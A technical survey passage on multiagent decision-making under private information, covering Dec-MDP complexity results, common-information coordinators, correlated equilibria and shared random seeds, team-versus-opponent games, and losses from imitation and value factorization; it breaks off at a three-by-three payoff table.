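The tiling proof concerns exactly optimal policies and does not establish that a nearly optimal one is hard to find. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, two agents that always answer 0 can break a rule only if the first cell is directly to the left of the second or directly above it, which happens about twice in a million draws. Their expected reward is therefore at least −0.000002, and the best possible is 0.

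*The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) studies approximation using a different model, the multi-prover interactive protocol. A verifier with limited computing power questions several provers that cannot talk to each other, like the referee in the CHSH game. Babai, Fortnow and Lund had shown in 1991 that two provers are enough to verify any "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP. If the true answer is "no", the provers fail the verifier's checks with substantial probability, whatever they say. The best possible score therefore differs clearly between true and false claims, and any method that reliably came close to it could tell them apart. The paper concludes that approximation does not lower some of the complexity bounds. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) summarizes the result as showing that approximating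 the optimum of a Dec-MDP is still a NEXP problem.

For tasks without a fixed end, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a joint policy reaches a given value. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is already undecidable for a single controller with partial observations, and the team problem is at least as hard.

A planner can still approximate the best policy, despite undecidability, when later rewards count for less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 0.1 in total. The planner can ignore those later steps and solve a finite problem, but with two possible observations per step, that problem has about 18 trillion decision points per agent.

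### Tasks with easier structure

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for properties that make planning easier. The most useful one is independence. Two robots that try to meet on a grid are an example, if each robot's movements depend only on its own actions and each sees only its own position. The general condition has two parts:

- Independent transitions: the state splits into one part per agent, and each part changes only in response to that agent's actions.
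- Independent observations: what an agent observes depends only on its own part and its own action.

If the agents' observations together also reveal the state, each agent always knows its own part of the state exactly. Its earlier observations give it no further information about the other agent, so it can choose its action from its current position and the time. In the five-step example, each agent would then have 9 decision points instead of 31, and the pair would have $2^{18}$ joint policies, or 262,144, instead of $2^{62}$. The problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard, because the reward still depends on the agents' choices jointly.

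| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Dec-MDP | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP in which the agents try to reach a goal state | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| The same, with a single goal and equal costs for all actions | P-complete |

In the last case, each agent can take the quickest route to its own part of the goal. With several possible goals, the problem stays in P if an agent never benefits from switching goals on the way. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence lowers the complexity when the pooled observations do not reveal the state.

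They also found that allowing messages does not lower the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. If messages carry no penalty and reveal the state, the agents can send them at every step, and planning is in P. But a task may penalize messages so heavily that the best team never sends any, and the planner faces the original problem. Messages can also be modeled as ordinary actions and observations. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) uses translations of this kind to prove that its model is equivalent to a Dec-POMDP with communication.

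Large teams are easier to plan for when the agents are interchangeable, meaning that swapping two of them changes nothing about the transitions, rewards or observations. A planner then only has to decide how many agents follow each local policy. In an example from Karabulut and Braun, 12 agents each have two actions and two observations. Over two steps, each agent has 8 local policies, which gives about 69 billion joint policies but only 50,388 ways to divide the agents among the 8. For a fixed horizon, the work grows polynomially with the number of agents, but the number of local policies still grows very rapidly as the horizon gets longer.

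### Planning from common information

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed a general method for using the information agents share. They imagine a coordinator that sees only this common information. It gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible value of that agent's private information. Each agent also has the common information, so it can work out the prescriptions itself without a real coordinator.

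In the introductory example, two agents both see one common bit, and each sees one private bit. Each chooses one of two actions. A local policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so there are 16 policies per agent and 256 pairs. The coordinator instead handles the two values of the common bit separately. For each value, an agent has only four prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs to compare, or 32 in all.

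Over several steps, the coordinator faces an ordinary single-controller problem with partial observations. Its actions are the prescriptions, and its observations are the information that becomes common. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) describes the coordinator's belief, which covers both the state and every agent's private memory. This belief serves as the common belief state that the team otherwise lacks, which makes backward planning possible again.

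Suppose the two transmitters can hear whether each step brings a success, a collision or silence. If the coordinator has told both to send when they have a packet, a collision means that both had one, and silence means that neither did. If it has told only transmitter 1 to send, silence doesn't show whether transmitter 2 had one. The coordinator can interpret what it hears because it remembers its own prescriptions.

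The method does not remove the worst-case difficulty. If the agents share no information, the coordinator has to prescribe an action for every private history. In the five-step example, each agent has 16 private histories at the last step and so $2^{16}$ possible prescriptions, which gives more than four billion pairs of prescriptions for that step alone. If the agents learn each other's observations and actions one step late, only the latest observation is private, and the number of pairs falls to 16. But the common record then has 16,384 possible versions by the fifth step. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable as long as agents remember everything they have seen and done, because the number of possible common records times the number of possible private ones grows exponentially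 with time.

### Faster planning for agents that share information

To get around this growth, Liu and Zhang keep only the recent part of the common information. The coordinator can afford to forget the rest if new observations soon make up for it. Their condition for this is γ-observability. Let *b* and *b′* be two beliefs about the state, and let the matrix *O* give the probability of each joint observation in each state. For some γ above 0, every pair of beliefs must satisfy

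$$\lVert O^{\top}b - O^{\top}b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Under the condition, beliefs that differ a lot must predict clearly different observations. For example, γ is 0.7 when both agents listen in the tiger problem. The condition applies to the agents' combined observations, so an individual agent may see very little.

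Liu and Zhang show that finding even an approximate equilibrium for a team is PSPACE-hard if the agents have informative observations or share information, but not both. Their faster algorithms also need the coordinator's belief to depend only on the common information, not on the policies the agents used earlier. Signalling can break this condition. If agent 1's action depends on something only it has seen, what the action reveals depends on agent 1's policy, which a planner working backward from the last step hasn't chosen yet.

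When these conditions hold, a planner can find a nearly optimal joint policy in quasi-polynomial time for several standard forms of sharing. Quasi-polynomial time grows roughly as $n^{\log n}$, which is faster than polynomial but slower than exponential. For $n = 1{,}000$, $n^3$ is a billion, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. This is a large improvement in theory, but the running time may still be impractical.

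Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, extend the approach to agents that also decide what to share, at a cost. An information structure describes who knows what and when. It is quasi-classical if, whenever one agent's action influences another agent, the second agent knows everything the first one knew when it acted. The paper adds three conditions to this and to γ-observability, and shows what can go wrong if any one of them is missing:

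| Condition | Complexity if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The information structure is quasi-classical before the agents choose what else to share | PSPACE-hard |
| Agents decide what to share on the basis of common information only | NP-hard |
| Actions that do not affect the state stay out of the agents' later information | NP-hard |
| Even without any one agent, the others' combined observations distinguish any two beliefs | PSPACE-hard |

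The paper's algorithm splits each step into a communication step and an action step, then adds the actions of influential agents to the common information. This makes the coordinator's belief independent of earlier policies. The agents don't see those actions, but the algorithm can translate the solution back into policies that don't need them, without losing any reward. This extends the guarantee to some teams that share observations but not actions, which the earlier method could not handle. The paper gives eight sharing arrangements for which both planning and learning from samples take quasi-polynomial time. Its experiments use two small benchmarks with at most ten steps.

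Picking the coordinator's best set of prescriptions for a single step is NP-hard in general, even if the task ends immediately afterwards. For most of the eight arrangements, the paper avoids this by also assuming, among other things, that the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. The channel reward, $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, doesn't meet this condition because the collision term, $-2x_1x_2$, depends on both actions, but with only two transmitters it is easy to try every pair of prescriptions. The condition isn't needed in the one arrangement where agent 2 immediately learns everything agent 1 observes. In the channel example, that sharing alone would remove the whole loss.

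These results therefore have little relevance to teams that share nothing after deployment. Liu and Zhang mention centralized training as a common form of information sharing, but the policies in their theorems use the shared information when they act. Agents that see each other's observations only during training can't do this.

### What this means for trained agents

Because P and NEXP are proven to differ, NEXP-hardness rules out any deterministic training method that always finds the best local policies in polynomial time. Access to everyone's observations during training does not change this, because the problem is hard even when the planner has a complete description of the task. Most training relies on random sampling, however, and extending the conclusion to randomized methods requires a further, widely believed assumption.

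The result does not establish how hard any particular task is. Few practical tasks resemble the tiling task, in which each agent must store an arbitrary answer for every cell of a huge grid. For box pushing, planners have found policies within about 1% of the upper limit for local policies, even over 100 steps.

Training also searches a smaller set of policies. A neural network of fixed size cannot represent every table of $2^{31}$ entries, let alone a tiling of $10^{18}$ cells. If designers limit each agent to a deterministic controller with a modest number of memory states, deciding whether a good enough team exists falls from NEXP to NP, because a computer can write down and evaluate such controllers in polynomial time. But the best small controllers may earn less reward than the best policies overall.

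The difficulty of finding the best policy is separate from the amount of reward lost because information is private. In the channel example, the best local policy is obvious, but it earns only 1/2, while a central controller earns 3/4. In the tiling task with 1,024 cells on each side, the best policy may be extremely hard to find, but always answering 0 loses at most two millionths of a point.

A failure in training also doesn't show that a task is hard in this sense. Suppose two agents observe nothing and receive a reward of 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is clearly best. But if each agent starts out choosing B with a probability below one third, B yields a lower average reward than A for both, and gradient training lowers that probability further. The team settles on both choosing A, where neither agent can improve the reward by changing only its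 own choice. Nayyar and colleagues call such a policy person-by-person optimal, and they note that planning one agent at a time can also get stuck at such a policy.

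## Correlated equilibrium and teams facing an opponent

A team with one known reward loses nothing by fixing its random seed in advance. This no longer holds when the agents have different rewards, or when an opponent can respond to the team's policy. In both cases a random signal can help, and its value depends on who can see it.

### The game of chicken

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. The table lists driver 1's payoff first:

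| | Driver 2 yields | Driver 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own part. Chicken has three Nash equilibria: two in which one driver always dares and the other always yields, and one in which both randomize. If driver 2 yields with probability *p*, driver 1 gets $6p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 4p$ from yielding and $7p$ from daring. Driver 1 is willing to randomize only if these payoffs are equal, so *p* = 2/3. Each driver then averages 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

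Robert Aumann proposed a wider notion in 1974. A correlation device draws a pair of recommendations from a distribution that both drivers know, and shows each driver only its own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither driver can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. In the notation of *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, σ(**a**) is the probability of recommending joint action **a**, $u_i$ is agent *i*'s payoff, and $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. For every agent *i* and every rule φ that replaces recommended actions with others,

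$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \sigma(\mathbf{a})\, u_i(\mathbf{a}) \ge \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \sigma(\mathbf{a})\, u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})$$

Suppose the device recommends yielding to both drivers half the time, and otherwise recommends daring to one of them, chosen by a fair coin. There are two constraints to check:

- A driver whose signal is "dare" knows that the other's signal is "yield". Daring earns 7 and yielding earns 6, so the driver obeys.
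- A driver whose signal is "yield" knows that the other's signal is also "yield" with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Yielding earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and daring earns 7 × 2/3 = 14/3. The driver has nothing to gain by disobeying.

Each driver averages 6/2 + 7/4 + 2/4 = 5.25, for a total of 10.5. No correlated equilibrium has a higher total. Let *a* be the probability that both yield, *b* that only driver 2 yields, and *c* that only driver 1 does. Driver 1 obeys the signal "yield" only if $6a + 2c \ge 7a$, so *a* is at most 2*c*. Likewise, driver 2 obeys it only if *a* is at most 2*b*. Adding these inequalities gives $a \le b + c$, so *a* is at most 1/2. The total payoff is $12a + 9(b + c)$, which is at most $9 + 3a$, and therefore at most 10.5.

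The drivers can't get this result just by yielding as often as they do under the device, which is three quarters of the time. If they did so independently, each would average 5.06, and either could raise that to 5.25 by always daring if the other didn't change.

### Why the signals have to be private

If both drivers can read the same seed instead of receiving private recommendations, they choose independently after reading its value *x*, and each knows what policy the other follows for that value. For neither to want to deviate, their choices must form a Nash equilibrium for every *x* that can occur. A public seed can therefore produce only averages of Nash equilibria. In chicken, the three Nash equilibria have total payoffs of 9, 9 and 9.33, so no public seed brings the total above 9.33, which the drivers can already get without one.

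| Signal | Both yield | Exactly one yields | Both dare | Average payoff per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, both randomize | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Public coin that picks who dares | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Private, three pairs equally likely | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Private, best distribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 |

The public coin prevents crashes but also prevents the drivers from both yielding, which has the highest total payoff.

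*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes the rise from 9.33 to 10.5 to a seed that every policy can read and a table that maps each seed value to a joint action. The gain also depends on giving each policy only its own part of the joint action, because a driver that could read both the seed and the table could tell when the other was about to yield and would dare then.

### Replacing the device with a conversation

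Teammates who can talk before play don't need a correlation device. They can list joint plans, pick one at random and each remember their own part. None of them has a reason to misuse what they know about the others' parts. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, treat such talk as equivalent to a correlation device.

Two rivals have a harder problem because both hear everything said. Each may also toss private coins, but the two players' coins remain independent given the conversation. The conversation therefore acts like a public seed, and the rivals can reach only averages of Nash equilibria.

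The drivers need a way to draw a pair of recommendations without either seeing the other's, and they can do this with sealed envelopes. They prepare four identical folders, each with one envelope per driver. In two folders, both envelopes contain "yield". The third folder has "dare" for one driver and "yield" for the other, and the fourth reverses this. The drivers check the contents, seal everything, and take turns shuffling the folders out of each other's sight. They then pick one folder, and each opens only its own envelope. Neither knows the final order, so each learns exactly what the device would have shown. Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin published a version in 2000 that replaces the envelopes with encrypted messages and works as long as neither player can break the encryption.

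### What learning algorithms find

Learning algorithms are often designed to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium. It only requires that obeying the device be at least as good as always playing one action chosen in advance, so φ in the inequality above must be constant. The two conditions coincide in chicken, because always daring differs from obeying only when the signal is "yield".

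Correlated equilibria and coarse correlated equilibria can differ when agents have three actions. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a device picks one move at random and recommends it to both players, so that they always tie. A player who instead commits to any one move before seeing the recommendation wins, ties and loses equally often, so gains nothing on average. The device is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows that the other will also play rock, and can win with paper.

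The coarse condition is useful because ordinary learning satisfies it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, which means that it belongs to a group of search problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Coarse correlated equilibria, in contrast, come from agents that each learn separately:

1. The agents play *T* rounds. In round *t* they follow a product policy $\pi^t$, and each adjusts its own part between rounds.
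2. An agent's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the others' behaviour unchanged. Many simple learning rules keep the average regret per round close to zero.
3. After training, the agents draw a round number *t* at random, and each replays its own policy from that round. An obedient agent then earns its average reward from training. An agent that always plays some fixed action earns what that action would have averaged in training, which is higher by at most the average regret.

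The coarse condition therefore holds with a small error. Every $\pi^t$ is a product policy, but their average usually isn't, so the agents need the round number as a shared seed when they execute the result.

Without the seed, the policies may no longer form an equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) gives an example in which one player scores by matching the other's action, and each plays action 1 a fifth of the time. If they keep these frequencies but choose independently, they match 68% of the time. The first player could raise this to 80% by always playing action 0, so it no longer has a reason to follow its policy.

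### V-learning and its shared seed

A Markov game extends this to many steps. All agents see the current state and choose actions at the same time, and each has its own reward. Low regret is harder to achieve because an agent's action also changes which states come next. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) solves the problem one state at a time. For each state and step, an agent keeps an estimate of its future reward and a small learning algorithm that adjusts its action probabilities. The agent uses only the state and its own actions and rewards.

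To come within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents need a number of training episodes proportional to $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. *H* is the number of steps, *S* the number of states and *A* the largest number of actions that any agent has. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, but *A* is only 10. Reaching a full correlated equilibrium requires a different learning rule, and the number of episodes then grows with $A^2$ instead of *A*.

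Training needs no coordination, but executing the result does:

1. Every agent receives the same random seed and uses it to draw a training episode *k*.
2. At each step, the agents see the state and look up its earlier visits, meaning those at the same step in episodes before *k*.
3. They use the seed to draw one of these visits, with more weight on recent ones. In a two-step game with three earlier visits, the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.
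4. Each agent acts by its own policy from the episode of that visit, and this episode becomes the new *k*.

All agents see the same states and hold the same seed, so they always draw the same visit, and one broadcast at the start is enough for the whole run. Jin and colleagues point out that this also saves memory. A table of joint probabilities for the ten agents would have ten billion entries for each state and step, while V-learning stores 100 per training episode. Two players with exactly opposed rewards don't need the shared seed. Each can run the procedure with its own random numbers, and the result is close to a Nash equilibrium.

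The guarantee doesn't cover every way an agent could use the seed. The coarse version compares obeying the recommendation only with policies that ignore the seed, and the full version also compares it with policies that respond to the agent's own recommended action. An agent that also knew the others' stored policies could use the seed to predict their actions, and might then gain by deviating, as in rock-paper-scissors.

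### How many common random bits later methods need

In V-learning, the episode number *k* carries information from step to step, so an agent's action can depend on earlier states. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) looked for policies that depend only on the current state and the step number. They proved that if policies cannot use the step number, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard, including when there are only two players who take turns. When policies can use it, their algorithm SPoCMAR learns an approximate equilibrium efficiently, but its agents need common random bits both during and after training.

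Daskalakis and colleagues bound the total at about $H^7S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ bits, again up to logarithmic factors. With ten steps, ten states, ten actions and ε = 0.1, that is $10^{14}$ bits, or 12.5 terabytes. Running the finished policy takes far fewer bits, because at each step the agents only have to choose the same entry from their stored records of past actions. With a billion entries for each state and step, one choice takes about 30 bits and a ten-step run takes about 300.

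In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) have the agents draw all their common bits before training starts, so the basic method needs no communication. A faster version requires the agents to occasionally send each other one-bit messages about whether to update their policies. It reduces the number of training episodes from about $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ for SPoCMAR to $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many episodes instead of eight.

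*Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) gives a method whose error after *T* rounds of training is proportional to log *T*/*T*, compared with $(\log T)^5/T$ for the best earlier method. At a million rounds, the logarithmic terms differ by a factor of about 36,000, although the constants in the two bounds also matter. The method assumes that each agent can obtain its exact expected reward and next-state probabilities under the others' current policies, while V-learning works from sampled experience. Execution still starts with a seed that all agents share.

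The approach has changed little since. In *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026), execution still involves drawing a past visit to the current state, but with equal weights. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) applies such learning to a smart grid. Its agents keep their actions and rewards private but all observe the same state.

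### What changes with local observations

All these methods let every agent see the state, and Jin and colleagues explicitly exclude partial observation. With local observations, their execution procedure fails at the second step. Suppose agent 1's current observation occurred three times in training and agent 2's occurred fifty times. The same random number then selects different training episodes for the two agents, so they combine policies they never used together.

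The agents can avoid this by drawing one training episode at the start and each following its local policy from that episode for the whole run. This is a shared-seed policy, so agents with local observations can execute it. But the guarantee no longer applies, because it relies on low regret at each state and assumes that every agent sees the state. Low regret over entire policies would be enough, but according to Jin and colleagues no computationally efficient algorithm achieves it for Markov games in general. A second method in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* learns distributions over entire policies, but it guarantees only that no agent gains by switching to another policy in a limited set, and it also assumes that every agent sees the state.

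Private information also adds conditions that an equilibrium must meet. A driver that knows its own brakes are weak may obey "yield" but not "dare", so each of the device's recommendations must be worth following whatever the agent privately observes. Liu and Zhang's algorithms for agents that share some of their information, described in the previous section, handle part of this problem.

### A team against an opponent

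Next, suppose the agents share one reward again but face an opponent who wants to minimize it. The opponent knows the team's policy but not the results of its random draws. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied this situation in 1997. They called the best outcome for a team whose members randomize independently the team-maxmin equilibrium. If $U(\pi, b)$ is the team's expected reward when it follows policy π and the opponent plays *b*, the team's value is

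$$V_{\text{ind}} = \max_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_{n-1}} \min_b\, U(\pi_1 \times \dots \times \pi_{n-1},\, b)$$

*n* is the number of players, including the opponent. A team with a hidden shared seed can choose any distribution over joint actions, and gets the value $V_{\text{cor}}$.

A team facing an opponent can no longer safely fix its random seed in advance, because an opponent who knows the resulting plan can choose the best response to it. If the opponent knows only the distribution over plans, it must choose one response to all of them.

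In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) call the ratio $V_{\text{cor}}/V_{\text{ind}}$ the price of uncorrelation. Their worst case is a matching game in which each of the *n* players, including the opponent, picks one of *m* actions. The team scores 1 if all the players pick the same action and 0 otherwise.

- **With a shared seed**, the teammates all pick the same random action. Whatever the opponent picks, it matches with probability 1/*m*. The team can't do better, because an opponent who picks at random matches any joint action at most 1/*m* of the time.
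- **With private coins**, each teammate picks every action with probability 1/*m*. All *n* − 1 of them hit the opponent's action with probability $1/m^{n-1}$. This is also the best they can do. The opponent picks the action *b* for which the product $\pi_1(b)\cdots\pi_{n-1}(b)$ is smallest, and the smallest product is no larger than the geometric mean over all *m* actions. For each teammate, the geometric mean of its *m* probabilities is at most their ordinary mean, 1/*m*, so the product is at most $1/m^{n-1}$.

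The ratio is

$$\frac{1/m}{1/m^{n-1}} = m^{n-2}$$

A team of two, with ten actions per teammate, scores 0.1 with a shared seed and 0.01 without one. Adding a third teammate leaves the score with a seed at 0.1 but lowers the score without one to 0.001.

If rewards are not negative, acting independently reduces the reward a team can guarantee by a factor of at most $m^{n-2}$. Basilico and colleagues prove this by turning any correlated policy into an independent one. Teammate 1 plays each action as often as it did under the correlated policy, and every other teammate chooses with equal probability among the actions it ever played. If a joint action had probability *p* under the correlated policy, teammate 1 now plays its part with probability at least *p*, and each of the other *n* − 2 teammates does so with probability at least 1/*m*. The joint action therefore keeps a probability of at least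 $p/m^{n-2}$. This holds for every joint action the team used, so the team's reward against any opponent is at least $1/m^{n-2}$ of what it was.

For two teammates with ten actions each, the independent policy keeps at least a tenth of the correlated value, and in the matching game it keeps only a tenth. If the second teammate uses only two of its ten actions, the pair keeps at least half.

A team without a seed may also score much less than it would with its best independent policy. In the matching game, suppose both teammates always pick action 1 and the opponent always picks action 2. The team scores 0, and neither teammate can change this alone, because the other would still pick action 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, although the teammates could guarantee 0.01 by randomizing.

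### How large the price is in other games

Most games are less severe than the matching game, which gives no payoff for a near miss. For each combination of player count and action count, Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. With two teammates, the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew to 150. The true average may be slightly lower, since the researchers could only use the best independent policy their solver found. The ratio rose with the number of players but stayed close to 1 even with four teammates, probably because good policies in random games use only a few actions, which limits the loss from acting independently. In one structured class, a model of firms competing on price, the ratio appeared to keep rising with the number of actions.

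Independence also makes planning harder. A linear program finds the best correlated policy, although its size grows exponentially with the number of teammates. Finding the best independent policy is FNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding solutions to NP problems. One practical method improves one teammate's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. It came close to the solver's results in the experiments, but if every teammate starts with one fixed action, it can get stuck at a value of 0, as in the matching game. Starting from uniform random choices guarantees at least $1/m^{n-1}$ of the best independent value.

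*Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) shows that the loss from uncorrelated randomness can be much smaller when an opponent can only raise the team's costs. In the game, a team of agents travels through a road network, and an interceptor adds a toll to one road. Suppose there are ten separate roads to the destination. The team pays 1 for each road it uses, however many agents travel on it, plus a toll of 10 if it uses the tolled road.

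With a shared seed, all agents take the same random road, and the expected cost is 1 + 10/10 = 2. Two agents with private coins use 1.9 different roads on average, so their expected cost is 1.9 × 2 = 3.8, and the ratio of costs is 1.9. With ten agents the ratio is about 6.5, and it never exceeds 10, however many agents there are. In the matching game, by contrast, each extra teammate multiplies the ratio by ten.

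### Games with several moves

In a longer game, a team may lack shared randomness, information about what its members have seen, or both. Celli and Gatti separate the two by comparing three teams. The first has no device. The second has a correlation device, which gives each teammate a complete plan before the game starts. The third has a communication device, which receives reports of what the teammates observe during play and recommends actions based on them. The teams' values satisfy $V_{\text{com}} \ge V_{\text{cor}} \ge V_{\text{ind}}$.

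In one of their examples, the opponent moves first by picking one of *m* actions. One teammate, the spy, sees this choice but has no real action of its own. The others then choose without seeing anything, and the team scores 1 if all of them match the opponent. With ten actions, the values are:

| Team | Communication device | Correlation device | No device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy and one other teammate | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
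| Spy and two others | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Spy and three others | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The drop from 1 to 0.1 comes from private information, since the others can't learn what the spy saw from a seed. The further drop in the last column comes from the lack of shared randomness. This second drop does not occur when the spy has only one teammate, because a single acting agent has nobody to coordinate with.

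Both losses can become arbitrarily large as games grow. In example games with 1,024 possible endings, a communication device can multiply the value by 32 compared with a correlation device, and by 512 compared with no device. A correlation device can multiply it by 256 compared with none. The differences are again much smaller in random games. With two teammates and about 2,000 endings, the theoretical ratio between the two kinds of device can exceed 45, but the average in the experiments was below 2.

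Planning with a communication device takes polynomial time in the size of the game tree, because the team then acts like a single player who remembers everything. With only a correlation device, the problem is FNP-hard. Celli and Gatti prove that the seed can still be small, because some best policy mixes no more joint plans than the opponent has sequences of moves. Their algorithm therefore starts with a single joint plan. It finds the opponent's best policy against the current mixture, adds the team's best reply, and repeats until no new plan helps. It solved games with more than 2,000 endings within an hour.

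### Keeping the seed from the opponent

If the opponent can read the seed, the team gains nothing from it. For each value *x*, the teammates follow a product policy $\pi^x$, and the opponent can choose the best response to that policy. The team's value is then

$$\sum_x q(x)\, \min_b U(\pi^x, b) \le V_{\text{ind}}$$

because no product policy guarantees more than $V_{\text{ind}}$. Orzech and Rinard accordingly use the case of independent agents to model interceptors who can eavesdrop on the team.

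A team that relies on a leaked seed can do worse than one that never had a seed. In the matching game with ten actions, an opponent who reads the seed knows which action the teammates will pick and avoids it, so the team scores 0. If the two teammates had randomized independently, they would have scored 0.01.

The team's own actions can also reveal the seed. Suppose the teammates play the matching game twice and use the same random action both times. After the first round, the opponent knows their second action and can hold them to 0. If they instead draw the two actions independently before the game, the first reveals nothing about the second, and they average 0.1 per round. The seed therefore needs enough randomness for all the rounds, and the opponent must not be able to predict the unused part from what it has seen.

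An occasional leak does less damage. If the opponent reads the seed with probability ε, the two teammates score (1 − ε)/10 per round, which is more than the 0.01 they would score with private coins if ε is below 90%. With three teammates, the threshold is 99%.

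## How training can teach what agents cannot execute

The losses described so far would remain even if training always found the best policy that the agents can carry out. Training can add further losses if it targets behaviour that depends on another agent's observations, random draws or actions, or if it assigns the wrong value to a good joint choice that the agents could have made.

### Imitating a teacher that sees more

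Two robots carry a table towards an obstacle. Both must pass it on the left, at position −1, or both on the right, at +1. During training, a teacher picks the side from something that only robot 2 can see, and each side comes up half the time. Robot 1 learns by imitation, which means making the average squared difference between its own output *c* and the teacher's choice as small as possible. That average is

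$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1-c)^2 = 1 + c^2$$

It is smallest at *c* = 0, so robot 1 learns to walk straight into the obstacle, which the teacher never does.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, give the general rule. Let *Y* be the teacher's action for one agent, *S* what that agent can see, and *f* its learned rule. The error splits into two parts:

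$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(S))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] - f(S))^2\big]$$

The student cannot change the first part, and the second is zero when *f(S)* is the teacher's average action given *S*. More data or a larger network only brings the student closer to this average.

When there are only a few possible actions, students usually learn the teacher's probabilities and average those instead. In the channel example, two teachers that see both queues can each earn 3/4 while differing only when both transmitters have packets. In that case, one teacher always lets transmitter 1 send, and the other tosses a fair coin to decide which one sends.

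- With the fixed teacher, transmitter 1 learns to send whenever it has a packet, and transmitter 2 learns to send half the time. They earn 1/2, the most that local policies can earn.
- With the coin-tossing teacher, each transmitter learns to send a packet with probability 3/4. They earn $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{9}{16}) = \tfrac{15}{32}$, or about 0.47.

The drop from 3/4 to 1/2 comes from private information, and no training method could avoid it. The further 1/32 is a learning loss, which occurs because the students copy a teacher whose coin they cannot see.

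*AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the students should act differently from the teacher. Two agents must each cross through one of two passages, and each passage has room for two small agents or one large one. The agents' sizes change between episodes, and neither agent can see the other's size. A teacher that sees both sizes sends two small agents through the shorter passage together. Students that copy this can jam the passage when one of them is large. They would do better to always use different passages, but the teacher has no reason to demonstrate this.

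The paper proves that imitation recovers the best local policies if the students can reproduce an optimal teacher exactly, but few tasks with private information meet this condition. In its test of imitation, several agents controlled the legs of a simulated four-legged robot, and each saw only its own part of the robot. The teacher saw the full state and earned high rewards in training, but the students that copied it did poorly when they acted alone.

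### Value factorization and a three-by-three game

Other methods use no teacher and learn the value of each joint action, $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, as a combination of one utility per agent, $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. After training, each agent takes the action with its highest utility. This works only if the agents' best local choices together form the best joint action, a requirement called the individual-global-max (IGM) condition.

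*Decentralized Asymmetric DQN* (Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues, 2026) describes the two classic ways to ensure that agents' local choices maximize the learned joint value. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the agents' utilities, so that $Q = \sum_i Q_i$. QMIX combines them in a mixing network whose output never falls when one of the utilities rises. Both methods constrain how the utilities combine, which can make the learned value wrong.

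Kyunghwan Son and colleagues, who introduced the IGM condition in 2019, showed this with a one-step game:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

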